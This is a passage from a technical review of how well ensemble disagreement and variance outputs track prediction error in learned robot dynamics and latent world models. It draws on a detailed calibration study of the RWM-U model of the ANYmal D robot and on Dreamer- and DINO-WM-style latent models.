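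Real ensembles also share an architecture, which can push all the members towards the same extrapolation. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that compute each node's value partly from its neighbours' values. One task was to fill in missing traffic speeds on a road network. An ensemble of five networks with variance outputs assigned the true speeds about a third of the likelihood per test point that a single fixed Gaussian did. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the roads where it had data. A Gaussian process on the same roads became less certain away from the data, as it should, and had the best likelihood of all.

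On other regression tasks, ensembles of graph networks typically raised the likelihood of test data by about 5% over a single network, compared with about 20% in a computer-vision benchmark. The gain was no larger when Vieira and colleagues chose test data that differed from the training data. They used the way these networks smooth values across neighbours to derive a limit on how much ensemble members can disagree. Their result shows that a shared architecture can suppress disagreement, but other architectures lack this smoothing, so we can't use the result to estimate how much suppression occurs in a model like PETS.

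### Different inputs with the same features

A neural network turns its input into features, the values in its hidden layers, and uses them to make predictions. *Feature collapse* happens when very different inputs produce nearly the same features. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, says this causes overconfident predictions and credits van Amersfoort and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2020.

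If the members of an ensemble share an encoder that maps a staircase and a flat floor to the same features, each member makes the same prediction for both, so disagreement between members cannot distinguish them. Features that are merely close cause a similar problem. Suppose the shared encoder φ places φ(x) and φ(x′) a distance δ apart, and each member's prediction changes by at most L per unit of distance between features. Each member's predictions for x and x′ then differ by at most Lδ, so the standard deviation across members also differs by at most Lδ. If Lδ is small and the members agree on a familiar x, they must nearly agree on x′ too, however unusual x′ is. Members with separate encoders can avoid this if the encoders don't all map the same inputs to similar features.

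There is an argument, though not a proof, that high-dimensional inputs make uncertainty estimation harder. An encoder that turns a camera image into a short vector has to discard most of the image, and nothing in the loss preserves a feature that never varied in the training data. If every recorded floor was dry, the encoder can discard the shine of a wet floor along with the pattern of the wallpaper. Ignoring the wallpaper helps the model work in other rooms, but training provides no way to determine in advance which of the two features will matter.

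### Hard cases that training neglects

The variance outputs in a PETS-style model have a problem of their own, and it follows from the gradients of the loss. For one coordinate, with predicted mean μ, variance σ² and true outcome y, the gradients of the negative log-likelihood are

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = [σ² − (y − μ)²] / 2σ⁴

Once the predicted variance matches the squared error, the gradient for the mean has size |y − μ| / (y − μ)² = 1/|y − μ|. An error of 0.1 then produces a gradient of size 10, and an error of 2 produces one of size 0.5. Under ordinary squared-error loss, the sizes would be 0.1 and 2. Training by likelihood therefore concentrates on points that the network already predicts well.

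Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, show that this is equivalent to sampling each training point with a probability proportional to 1/σ². The network predicts a large variance in regions it fits badly, which reduces their weight in training, so the fit stays bad.

One demonstration of this used a sine curve with very little noise, y = 0.4 sin(2πx) plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, but one trained by likelihood still missed part of the curve after 10 million. By then, the effective chance of sampling a point from the missed part had dropped to about a hundredth of its normal value.

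Their correction, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, and β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. With β = 0.5, the gradients for the points with errors of 0.1 and 2 both have magnitude 1.

Seitzer and colleagues also trained dynamics models, with five seeds for each loss. In ObjectSlide, a one-dimensional task in which an agent pushes an object, changing β from 0 to 0.5 cut the root-mean-square error from 0.0192 to 0.0064. In a three-dimensional task with a robot arm, the same change cut the error from 0.00163 to 0.00096, and the predicted variances also fitted the data better. The original loss had neglected the most important points in ObjectSlide, where objects interacted. Some losses based on Student's t-distribution,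 which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, reached higher likelihoods than β-NLL but predicted the movements less accurately.

On the test curve used by Abbas and colleagues, a large predicted variance was a useful sign of a bad fit, but it can also keep a capable network from improving that fit.

These problems can occur without high dimension, since the sine curve has one input and one output. A large state could plausibly make them worse, because one network must fit all the coordinates and the easy ones would get most of the weight, but Seitzer and colleagues did not test this. RWM-U's variance outputs shrink for a different reason, the sampled squared-error loss that Singh found in its code.

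### Larger networks that agree too much

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, observed that separately trained large image classifiers disagreed less than small ones, even though more weights give a network more ways to fit the same data. They trained ensembles of ten networks, varying the width of the hidden layers and the number of training images. They measured disagreement by *mutual information*, the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. It is zero when all the members output the same probabilities.

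On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, disagreement was low for wide networks trained on few images, where Fellaji and Pennerath expected it to be highest. They call this region the hole. In the hole, the networks also disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes, than about new CIFAR-10 photographs. They should have disagreed more about the house numbers, so using disagreement to detect them was worse than guessing. Narrow networks trained on many images failed in the same way, so width cannot be the whole explanation.

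Kirsch proposed that a single wide network acts like an ensemble. If separately trained networks vary around their common average with variance v, the average of M networks varies with variance v/M. The standard deviation among averages of 64 networks is therefore an eighth of that among single networks, but averaging doesn't reduce any error that all the networks share. Kirsch proved that disagreement between such averages vanishes as M grows. In an experiment on a noisy sine curve with four data points, the disagreement shrank even far from the data.

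A single wide network may average over its units in a similar way, but this is still a hypothesis. As evidence for it, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide digit classifier, and together they recovered most of the disagreement of an ordinary ensemble. Kirsch notes that this does not prove that averaging caused the collapse.

Kirsch also suggests a link with the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which he says every random start leads to the same function. Young's formula casts doubt on that claim. Networks in this theory behave like linear models, and in a linear model the starting weights still affect predictions in directions the data do not cover. Networks with different random starts stop disagreeing only if the random starting contribution disappears, for instance because α is very small or weight decay removes it.

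Young does prove a collapse in another setting, where networks learn from many past tasks. Each task has a hidden coin that decides the outcome, and the data available before the prediction carry no information about the coin. The best prediction is therefore 50–50, which every well-trained ensemble member learns to make. In Young's experiment, the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the correct epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. A dynamics model trained on many robots with different hidden loads could face the same problem if its recent observations did not reveal the load. Its members would agree on predictions for an average robot, and the uncertainty about the load would appear only in the variance each member outputs.

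Later work suggests that disagreement does not always fall as networks grow. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement rose with the size of one type of image network when they used a variational method, barely changed when they used dropout, and fell with size in vision transformers. It is also doubtful that disagreement should rise with size. They point out that many settings of the weights compute the same function, so extra weights may add duplicates rather than new hypotheses. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) finds that ensembles do not fully represent uncertainty about such weights, but Young notes that this uncertainty need not affect the predictions.

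Part of the collapse in estimated epistemic uncertainty comes from how it is measured. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose et al., 2026) shows that a finite ensemble of confident classifiers cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four of five members are certain of one class and the fifth gives another class a 10% chance. The members' average entropy, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, is 0.065, and their mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is 0.033. Two thirds of the uncertainty is therefore classed as aleatoric, although only one member is uncertain. If nine of ten members are certain and the tenth gives the other class a 20% chance, the average prediction is the same, but the aleatoric share falls to about half.

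In their experiments, the epistemic share fell to about 20% in the largest networks, but those networks were also more accurate and better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes. Kirsch likewise found that detection improved slightly with width on the digits. Disagreement can therefore still rank inputs well when it is smaller. The limit that Christensen and colleagues describe does not apply to the variance of means in a PETS-style model, because the means of Gaussians can differ by any amount, however small their variances.

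The strongest evidence against the collapse argument comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared how fast disagreement and shared error fall as models grow. In pairs of models from the Qwen family, disagreement scaled as N^−0.118 and shared error as N^−0.276, where N is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size would cut disagreement by 24% and shared error by 47%. If the two were equal at first, disagreement's share of the total reducible error would rise from 50% to 59%. The other model families showed the same trend, although its strength depends on an estimate of how well a perfect model could predict the text.

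This result weakens the claim that ensembles become useless as models grow, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues stress that ensembles cannot detect error that all their members share. They also found that models that split halfway through training disagree about 63% less than independently trained models, which is a concern for ensembles whose members share most of their parts. None of these studies used a dynamics model. The nearest evidence is the Acrobot experiment by Abbas and colleagues, where disagreement stopped tracking the error during longer training, in networks with only four hidden units.

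### The dimension of the data

The number of coordinates in a state, its *nominal dimension*, can change without making prediction harder. Suppose an engineer adds 1,000 readings from sensors that never change to ANYmal D's 45 numbers. Any model can learn to predict these readings, so they add almost nothing to the sum of squared disagreements. But that sum is now divided by 1,045 instead of 45, so the root-mean-square disagreement drops to about a fifth of its former value.

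Learning depends more on the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent quantities that describe the data, than on how many numbers represent them. The T-shaped block has an intrinsic dimension of five, although DINO-WM represents each frame with 98,304 numbers. The recordings of ANYmal D come from one robot with one gait, and a steady gait traces something close to a loop through the 45-dimensional space. If the data lie near such a low-dimensional surface, most of the empty space around it is irrelevant as long as the robot stays near the surface too. Rosso and colleagues cite theoretical work that links the intrinsic dimension of the data to how fast a network's error falls as more data are added.

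Errors in many coordinates can also cancel. If a reward depends on the average of D coordinates whose errors are independent and equally large, the error in the average is 1/√D of a single error, or 15% for 45 coordinates. Errors cancel less when they are correlated. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the error in the average is 35% of a single error for 45 coordinates, and adding more coordinates never reduces it below about 32%.

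The low-dimensional surface helps only while the agent stays on it, and a planner that searches for high predicted reward may take the agent off it. In a linear model, data that fill a flat five-dimensional surface in a 45-dimensional space provide no information about the other 40 directions, no matter how much data is collected on the surface.

Lu and colleagues measured how much this can matter when the nominal dimension stays fixed. They trained ensembles on recordings of HalfCheetah and tested them on recordings from other policies. The total ensemble standard deviation had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the squared error. They then trained policies inside the model without a penalty, picked those whose returns the model most overestimated, and compared the model's predictions along their trajectories with the simulator. The correlation fell to 0.61, although the state still had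 17 dimensions. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with an 11-dimensional state, the correlation was 0.79 in both tests.

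## Does the estimate match the size of the error on a real robot's data?

The rank correlations that Lu and colleagues measured on HalfCheetah and Hopper show how well the uncertainty estimates rank the errors, not how well they match the errors' size. RWM-U, a model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, lets us check both. Its developers trained walking policies inside the model and ran them on physical robots. In November 2026, Singh published a detailed comparison of the released model's uncertainty with its errors.

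### The model and the robots

Li, Krause and Hutter introduced RWM-U in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*. RWM-U extends their earlier Robotic World Model (RWM), which predicts a robot's motion without an uncertainty estimate. The state of the ANYmal D robot has 45 numbers. Nine describe the body's velocity, its rotation and the direction of gravity as the robot senses it. The other 36 are a position, a velocity and a torque for each of 12 joints.

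Both models train on their own rollouts. The trunk, a recurrent network with two layers of 256 units, first receives 32 recorded steps. The model then predicts the next eight, taking each prediction as its next input, and the loss is the average error over those eight steps. The usual alternative, *teacher forcing*, supplies the true state before every prediction, so the model never trains on inputs that contain its own errors.

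Li and colleagues report training RWM-U on six million recorded steps, about 33 hours at 50 steps a second. They trained policies in rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds, and reduced the reward by λ times the disagreement among the five heads.

ANYmal D and the Unitree G1, a humanoid, walked at λ = 1. At λ = 0.2, they moved unstably and collided with things, although the model had predicted high rewards. At λ = 2, they stood still or made small, useless movements.

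The best policy scored 0.91 on the real ANYmal D, on a normalised scale. Its model had trained on 800,000 simulated steps and 200,000 real ones, or about an hour of real walking. With a million simulated steps and no real ones, the score was 0.82. The policy that had collected the data scored 0.79, and a policy trained in a carefully tuned simulator, without a learned model, scored 0.88. With more real data, the score fell to 0.78 at 400,000 real steps and 0.59 at 600,000. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of falls and other risky events in the real recordings.

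According to the paper's abstract, these policies surpass the ones trained in the simulator. ETH Zurich's project page describes the two as "comparable", which is safer because the lead is 0.03 and the better score has a reported margin of ±0.03.

### How Singh tested the uncertainty

The RWM-U paper plots disagreement and error rising together during a rollout and concludes that disagreement can serve as a "trust metric". It reports neither their correlation nor the coverage. Singh measured both on the released model and rebuilt the model to train new copies. Before training, the rebuilt network's outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code.

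The released data are ten 20-second episodes of ANYmal D walking on flat ground, and they probably come from a simulator. All twelve actions are exactly zero at each reset, which Singh recognised as characteristic of Isaac Lab, a robot simulator. *Implementation Analysis*, a third party's documentation of the code, adds that the data columns match those of the simulated pretraining task. The model was built for a real robot, but the measurements probably do not include the sensor noise and wear of a physical machine.

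Singh took two non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps from each episode, which gives 20 trajectories. In each trajectory, the model receives 32 true steps and predicts the remaining 368. Neighbouring steps of one walk are not independent, so Singh calculated the margins of error by resampling whole trajectories.

No file lists the released model's training data, which may have included these episodes. Singh therefore split the ten episodes into five pairs and trained new models five times, holding out a different pair each time. At 368 steps on the held-out episodes, models trained by teacher forcing had 5.9 times the error of models trained on rollouts, and rollout training had the lower error on all ten episodes. At a single step, however, teacher forcing was slightly better on short test windows.

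### Good order, wrong size

Over 100 steps, the released model's disagreement had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with its error. Both quantities tend to grow as a rollout gets longer, so a simple step counter would also correlate with the error. Disagreement tracked the error better than the counter did at every horizon from eight steps on. Another readily available signal is the distance that the model predicts the state will move in one step. On 70 shorter stretches of 100 predicted steps, the Pearson correlation with error was 0.68 for disagreement and 0.40 for that distance. Over whole trajectories, this comparison was inconclusive.

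Disagreement identifies bad rollouts more reliably than it identifies when a rollout goes bad. Over 368 steps, the Pearson correlation between disagreement and error was 0.61 across all points and 0.88 between the averages of the 20 trajectories. The correlation across all points fell to 0.42 after Singh removed the effects of each trajectory's difficulty and elapsed time. Over the first 8 or 32 steps, the remaining correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

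The size of the disagreement never matched the size of the error. The table gives coverage over all steps up to each horizon, first for the released model and then after two corrections. The factor is the multiple by which the one-sigma error bars would have to be lengthened to contain 68% of the errors. Its range comes from ten fits, each leaving out one episode.

| Steps | Within 1σ | Within 2σ | Factor needed | Within 1σ, one fixed factor | Within 1σ, factor per horizon | Within 2σ, factor per horizon |
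|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 30% | 6.3–6.8 | 69% | 69% | 86% |
| 8 | 10% | 20% | 10.4–12.4 | 51% | 68% | 85% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 9.3% | 28.9–31.9 | 26% | 68% | 84% |
| 368 | 3.6% | 7.2% | 40.3–43.0 | 21% | 68% | 84% |
| Gaussian target | 68% | 95% | 1 | 68% | 68% | 95% |

The shortfall at one step was fairly even across the 45 state numbers, so a few bad sensors did not cause it. The figures at 100 steps may understate the shortfall. In Singh's own models, the ratio of error to spread over 100 steps was about a third lower on training episodes than on held-out ones, though there was no clear difference at one step.

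*RWM-U Execution Check*, an earlier and smaller test that reran the same released model in May 2026, reached a more favorable conclusion. It found a Pearson correlation between the estimate and the error of 0.29 across all points in 32 rollouts, and 0.70 after averaging the rollouts at each step. It called this consistent with a "well-calibrated" estimator. Neither number can support that, because correlation does not measure whether the estimate matches the size of the error. The check also treated the ten episodes as one continuous walk. If it drew its starting points at random, about a fifth of its rollouts crossed from one episode into the next, which may partly explain why 0.29 is so far below Singh's 0.61.

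### Why the spread is too small

For one-step predictions, the input is a true state, so no error has accumulated, but coverage is still only 16%. Some shortfall is expected because chance and model inadequacy add to the error but not to the spread.

The shared trunk makes the shortfall worse. It has about 637,000 parameters and each head about 77,000, so the five heads share 89% of the parameters behind any one prediction. Singh trained five complete models from different random starts and compared them with ensembles that shared a trunk. On one pair of held-out episodes, the independent models' coverage was 50% at one step and 15% over 100 steps, compared with 36% and 8% for the shared-trunk ensembles. That pair provides only four trajectories, but on all 20 held-out trajectories, three independent models showed a similar gain of 6 percentage points over 100 steps.

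The shared trunk may not explain all of the difference. The five independent models have 3.5 times as many parameters as the shared-trunk ensemble, and they also predict better. Over 100 steps, smaller errors accounted for 29% of the improvement in the ratio of error to spread, and a larger spread accounted for the rest. When Singh shrank the independent models to match the shared-trunk ensemble in size, the improvement was too small to confirm with four trajectories.

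After the first step, averaging is another reason the estimate is too small. All five heads continue from the average of their predictions, so the spread at step 100 reflects only their disagreement about that step, while the error has accumulated over all 100 steps. The RWM-U paper describes its uncertainty as "effectively propagated over long horizons", which is not true of this procedure.

Singh changed the procedure so that each member continued from its own predictions. Coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, and the ratio of mean error to mean spread fell from 33 to a little over 2, compared with 0.8 for a calibrated Gaussian. Coverage was higher still when independent models were rolled out separately. It reached 60% with five models on the four trajectories of one held-out pair, and 48% with three models on all 20 trajectories.

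According to *Paper-to-Code Synthesis*, another page of the third-party documentation, the code that trains policies instead assigns one randomly chosen head to each simulated robot and carries that head's predictions forward, much as PETS does with its TS∞ particles. PETS can then compare particles that have drifted apart, but RWM-U doesn't compare its simulated robots with one another. The penalty for each robot is still the disagreement of all five heads about the next step from a single state, so it shouldn't accumulate here either. Singh did not test this version, but *RWM-U Execution Check* ran it and found nearly the same correlation with error, 0.289 instead of 0.295.

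### A loss with its minimum at zero

Each head also outputs a standard deviation σ, which is meant to represent randomness in the robot's motion. In the released model, σ is 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. The sampled loss in the RWM-U code, which is minimized at σ = 0, explains this low value better than Li and colleagues' interpretation that the environment has little randomness.

For each state number, the code draws a sample x = μ + σε, where μ is the predicted mean and ε is a random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is the squared distance between x and the true value y:

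(x − y)² = (μ − y)² + 2σε(μ − y) + σ²ε²

On average ε is 0 and ε² is 1, so the middle term vanishes and the expected loss is

E[(x − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ²

The derivative with respect to σ is 2σ, which is positive whenever σ is positive, so training always reduces σ, however large the error is. Randomness in the environment doesn't change this. If y varies around an average f with variance s², the expected loss becomes (μ − f)² + s² + σ². The s² term is constant, so the best σ is still zero.

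The likelihood loss in PETS prevents such a collapse, because it is lowest when the variance matches the squared error.

PETS-style models also keep σ between two learned limits and add a loss term that acts on those limits. In the RWM-U code, the upper limit equals the lower limit plus a gap, and the added term affects only the gap. Nothing stops the lower limit from falling, and σ can fall with it.

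Singh checked the algebra on artificial data whose true noise varied by a factor of 25 across the inputs. The same kind of head, trained with the sampled loss, produced a σ that was 22 times too small and almost identical at every input. When it was trained with the likelihood loss, which is in the code but switched off, the typical σ was 98% of the true value. Even then, σ followed the changes in the noise only weakly, and it followed them clearly enough to pass the test in only 11 of 20 random seeds.

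This fault is unlikely to have hurt the walking robots, since policy training never uses σ. Fixing it also doesn't fix the penalty. When Singh trained five independent models with the likelihood loss, their disagreement was no better calibrated than that of independent models trained with the sampled loss. The mistake also seems to be rare, since only one of ten public projects that use a PETS-style variance output offers the sampled loss, and there it is optional.

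At the speed Singh observed, σ could not have collapsed this far in the stated training time. The first author says this is because the released code is several revisions removed from the setup that trained the model. It is therefore uncertain how closely the model Singh measured resembles the ones used for the robot results.

### What rescaling repairs

The simplest fix is to scale the spread. A single factor fitted at one step works only at that horizon, and one-sigma coverage falls back to 26% over 100 steps and 21% over 368. A separate factor for each horizon, fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, brings coverage to 68% at every horizon.

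Only about 84% of errors still fall within two predicted standard deviations, compared with 95% for a Gaussian. The errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a Gaussian, and widening the error bars cannot change the shape of the distribution. A rule that depends on rare large errors, such as a limit on how far a joint may turn, would still fail too often.

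The evidence is weaker for episodes that the model has never seen. Singh checked 180 combinations of model, horizon and test set on the five held-out pairs, and rescaling brought coverage close enough to the target in only 72. Pooling the results gave 67% coverage over 100 steps, so combinations with too much coverage largely offset those with too little, which doesn't help an engineer with one model and one robot.

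The factors do not carry over between models either. The released model's factor is 6.6 at one step and 31 over 100 steps. Singh's shared-trunk ensembles have the same architecture, but their factors were 2.6 and 13 on the pair of held-out episodes with the most detailed measurements. Anyone who retrains the model therefore has to fit the table of corrections again.

### Can the penalty weight make up for it?

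A larger λ can correct an uncertainty estimate that is too small by a constant factor, but the released model's estimate is too small by a factor of 6.6 at one step and 42 over 368 steps. If λ is chosen to correct the first step, the penalty over the long rollout is about a sixth of what it should be. Choosing λ for the long rollout instead makes the first-step penalty more than six times too large, so the policy would avoid actions whose consequences the model predicts well.

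This argument assumes that the penalty should reflect the accumulated error, but Singh reads MOPO's theory as requiring it to cover only the error the model adds at each step, at the states the policy visits. On that reading, a ratio that grows with the horizon is not a fault, and one λ could be right throughout if the one-step factor is the same in all those states. The recordings cannot show whether it is, because they contain the true next step only for states the robot reached, while a policy in training spends most of its time in states the model predicted.

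### How the robots could walk anyway

A ranking of the disagreements and a well-chosen λ can explain much of the success on hardware. The policy has to learn which actions lead to states where the model is unreliable, and the ranking contains that information. The engineer sets the scale of the penalty by trying several values of λ. Singh also found that correcting the spread at each horizon did not change how rollouts ranked by total penalty.

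The factor needed to calibrate the estimate changes 4.7-fold between one step and 100. This could change which rollout looks best, because the policy weighs the penalty against the reward. Li and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 was too small and λ = 2 too large, and those values differ only fourfold. If the penalty had to match the accumulated error that closely, no single λ should have worked in rollouts of 100 steps. But λ = 1 did work, which is some evidence for the one-step reading of the penalty, though only if the models behind the robot results were miscalibrated in the same way as the released one.

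A ranking does not determine which λ to use. Li and colleagues compared values of λ by running the finished policies outside the model, which is the kind of trial that offline learning is meant to avoid. Another robot, or another version of the model, might need a different value and another set of trials.

It is also unclear how much of the success is due to disagreement in particular. Policies trained without a penalty collided and fell, so some penalty was necessary, but the paper does not compare disagreement with a penalty that takes less compute, such as the predicted size of each step. In Singh's tests, predicted step size also correlated with the error, though less strongly than disagreement did.

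The ranking comes from recordings of one robot walking with one gait on flat ground, and a single policy chose every action. A policy trained inside the model will try other actions, and the 0.90 may not hold for them. Singh trained no policies, so the tests do not show whether a penalty of the right size would have made the robot walk better.

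## Does disagreement track error when the model predicts in a learned latent space?

Disagreement ranked rollout errors well on the recordings of ANYmal D, a robot whose state is a list of 45 physical quantities. A world model that works from camera images instead predicts a *latent state*, a learned vector that represents an image or a history of images. Prediction error and disagreement between ensemble members are then both distances between learned vectors. In studies from 2026, disagreement still tended to track error for one-step predictions in situations close to the training data. Over long rollouts the link weakened or disappeared, and when a floor became slippery, disagreement stayed flat or fell while the errors grew.

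### Two kinds of latent space

Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, learns a *recurrent state-space model*, or RSSM. Its latent state has a deterministic part hₜ, which a recurrent network updates at every step to carry the history, and a random part zₜ, which the model draws from a probability distribution. In the version that Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied, hₜ has 200 numbers and zₜ has 30. Four networks share this latent state (the formulas leave out hₜ for simplicity):

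- The representation model q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) infers the latent state with the help of the newest image oₜ.
- The transition model p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) predicts the latent state without that image.
- The observation model p(oₜ | zₜ) reconstructs the image.
- The reward model p(rₜ | zₜ) predicts the reward.

Training adds up the following quantity over the steps of a recording and maximises its average:

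log p(oₜ | zₜ) + log p(rₜ | zₜ) − KL(q ‖ p)

The first two terms favour latent states from which the networks can recover the image and the reward. The KL divergence penalises any gap between the state inferred with the image and the state the transition model predicts without it. Training can close that gap by improving the prediction or by moving the inferred state towards it. The policy then trains on rollouts that use the transition model alone, because no new images arrive.

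*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the RSSM as providing "uncertainty-aware latent state estimation". That uncertainty is the spread of zₜ, which reflects randomness and whatever the images do not show. The spread does not necessarily grow where training data are missing, so researchers who want an epistemic estimate usually add a separate ensemble of small networks, as in Plan2Explore.

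In DINO-WM, Zhou and colleagues kept a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, fixed and trained only a transformer that predicts the next frame's patch features from recent features and actions. The loss is the squared distance between predicted and actual features, and every training input is a real frame. An optional decoder turns features back into pictures but doesn't affect the predictor. To plan, the agent receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final features are closest to the goal's features. In Push-T, the task with the T-shaped block, this search succeeded in 90% of 50 trials. The predictor outputs a single point with no variance, so an uncertainty estimate has to come from another source.

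*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) points out that the encoder, the dynamics and the decoder can each fail separately, and that later stages amplify an early failure. An ensemble of transition predictors covers only the dynamics, so it cannot flag scenes that the encoder has confused.

### What a distance between latent states measures

Distances in a learned latent space have no fixed scale. Multiplying every number in a Dreamer latent state by ten, and adjusting the networks that use it to compensate, leaves the predicted images and rewards unchanged but makes the standard deviation across ensemble members ten times as large. Two training runs can settle on different scales, so a threshold or penalty weight that suits one may not suit the other.

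A frozen encoder fixes the scale, but also how much each part of the image contributes to the feature distance. The crossbar of the T covers about 1.4% of the Push-T frame, so a small error spread across the background patches can produce a larger distance than a big error in the few patches that contain the block.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured how much feature error and physical error can differ. One of the models was LeWorldModel, which learns from video without a reward signal. Vakalis applied short pulses to the joints of a simulated cheetah, gave the same actions to three trained copies of the model, and compared the predicted and real changes after five steps. The predicted change in the whole feature vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change (cosine 0.85 to 0.89), but the part encoding torso speed was almost at right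 angles to the real one and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. All three copies predicted a pulse's effect on torso speed less accurately than a rule that assumed no effect.

Five predictors trained on DINOv2 features did not show this severe failure, but mainly because they predicted almost no effect. In a second task, in which a robotic finger spins a hinged object, only one of three LeWorldModel runs failed severely, although all three differed only in their random seeds.

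An ensemble that ranks latent errors well may rank physical errors badly. Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement in DINO-WM followed latent error much more closely than physical error.

### Rollouts that return to familiar states

Berger and colleagues trained RSSMs on four simulated tasks: swinging up a cart-pole, making a one-legged robot hop, and making two other robots run. They used five seeds per task and a million environment steps per run, and tested both Gaussian and discrete latent states. They measured disagreement across a separate ensemble of five networks. They also added a decoder to translate latent states into physical ones, which hardly changed how well the agents learned.

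For each trained model, they picked ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and ten with the highest. From each, they ran ten rollouts of 50 steps, with the policy choosing actions based on the predicted states. They then replayed the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the simulated ones.

The physical error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low throughout from familiar starts, while from unfamiliar starts it began high and soon fell to the same low level, even as the physical error kept growing. When the model received a real image at every step, the error stayed small from familiar starts and shrank from unfamiliar ones, so the decoder doesn't explain the growth.

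Berger and colleagues explain this with an *attractor*, a region of the latent space that pulls rollouts in. They projected the latent states onto two dimensions and plotted the typical movement at each point. A rollout from an unfamiliar start moved towards the paths that ordinary rollouts follow. By contrast, a PETS-style ensemble that predicts physical states became unstable on HalfCheetah, and its disagreement was high.

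An attractor in the learned dynamics can make disagreement fall while error grows. Suppose the latent state is one number, the training data lie near 0, and disagreement equals the distance from 0. The real system starts at 5 and stays there, but the model, starting from the same point, shrinks the number by a fifth at each step. After ten steps the model predicts 0.54, so disagreement has fallen from 5 to 0.54 while the error has risen from 0 to 4.46.

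*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model of a simulated car that had no training data from inside a forbidden rectangle. When a rollout drove the car into the rectangle, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place outside it. The latent state after such a jump looks ordinary, so the error has to be detected from the transition. A safety classifier that judged novelty from the latent state alone reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe states) of 77%. Judging the latent state together with the action raised this to 92%, and an ensemble of transition predictors reached 94%.

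Seo and colleagues also found latent disagreement useful in a harder task, where a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Without a filter on its actions, the arm failed in 41% of 1,000 trials. A filter trained to avoid only known hazards reduced this to 30%, and one that also avoided high disagreement reduced it to 20%.

Given these results, the low disagreement that Berger and colleagues measured late in a rollout may not be a fault. On Singh's reading of MOPO, a penalty needs to cover only the error that each step adds. After a rollout jumps to familiar states, the model may predict the following steps well, and low disagreement there would be correct. On that reading, disagreement needs to be high enough when the rollout departs from the real trajectory. The high initial disagreement in rollouts from unfamiliar starts fits this account, but rollouts from familiar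 starts accumulated error without any such peak.

Across 1,000 random starts per run, rollouts without images also systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, whereas predictions that used real images were accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions are those where a trained policy performs well, so a rollout that drifts towards them also drifts towards high reward.

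Part of this gap may come from the way the test replays actions. During a rollout, the policy reacts to each predicted state. The replay repeats the same actions regardless of the state the simulator reaches, so a hopping robot that lands slightly off balance cannot correct itself. If the policy could react in the simulator, it might earn more than the replay did, and the true overestimate of its return would be smaller.

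The evidence for the attractor itself is qualitative. The plots show two of more than 200 dimensions, using the best run for each task, and Berger and colleagues call the results observations rather than definitive findings. They also picked starting states with extreme disagreement, which would tend to lead to less extreme states even without an attractor.

The choice of ensemble may also limit the result. According to the appendix, its members predict the next deterministic state, which the recurrent network in a standard RSSM computes from the previous latent state and the action, without a new image. An ensemble trained on this target learns to imitate the recurrent network. Its disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar input, but it indicates little about how well the transition model predicts the environment from a familiar one. Members that predict the next image's content might behave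 differently, but they can also fail. In *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026), a Dreamer-style agent learned to evade pursuers, and its ensemble of transition models "collapsed to near-identical predictions".

### Disagreement against error in pixels

Khan and Šiljak tested the same assumption on DINO-WM in Push-T. They trained three predictors on different samples of the recorded episodes and measured the spread of the predictions. They also trained a *probe*, a small network that estimates the pusher's position and the block's position and angle from a latent state. This let them measure error in pixels. The frame is 512 pixels wide, and the limbs of the T-shaped block are 30 pixels thick. The probe was off by 2.7 pixels on held-out images and by 4.8 in the live simulations.

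They ran the ensemble in two modes. In *monitoring*, it received real frames and predicted one step ahead. In *open loop*, it received a real starting frame and the planned actions, then predicted up to 50 steps using its own earlier predictions as input. A planner that compares imagined rollouts works in open loop.

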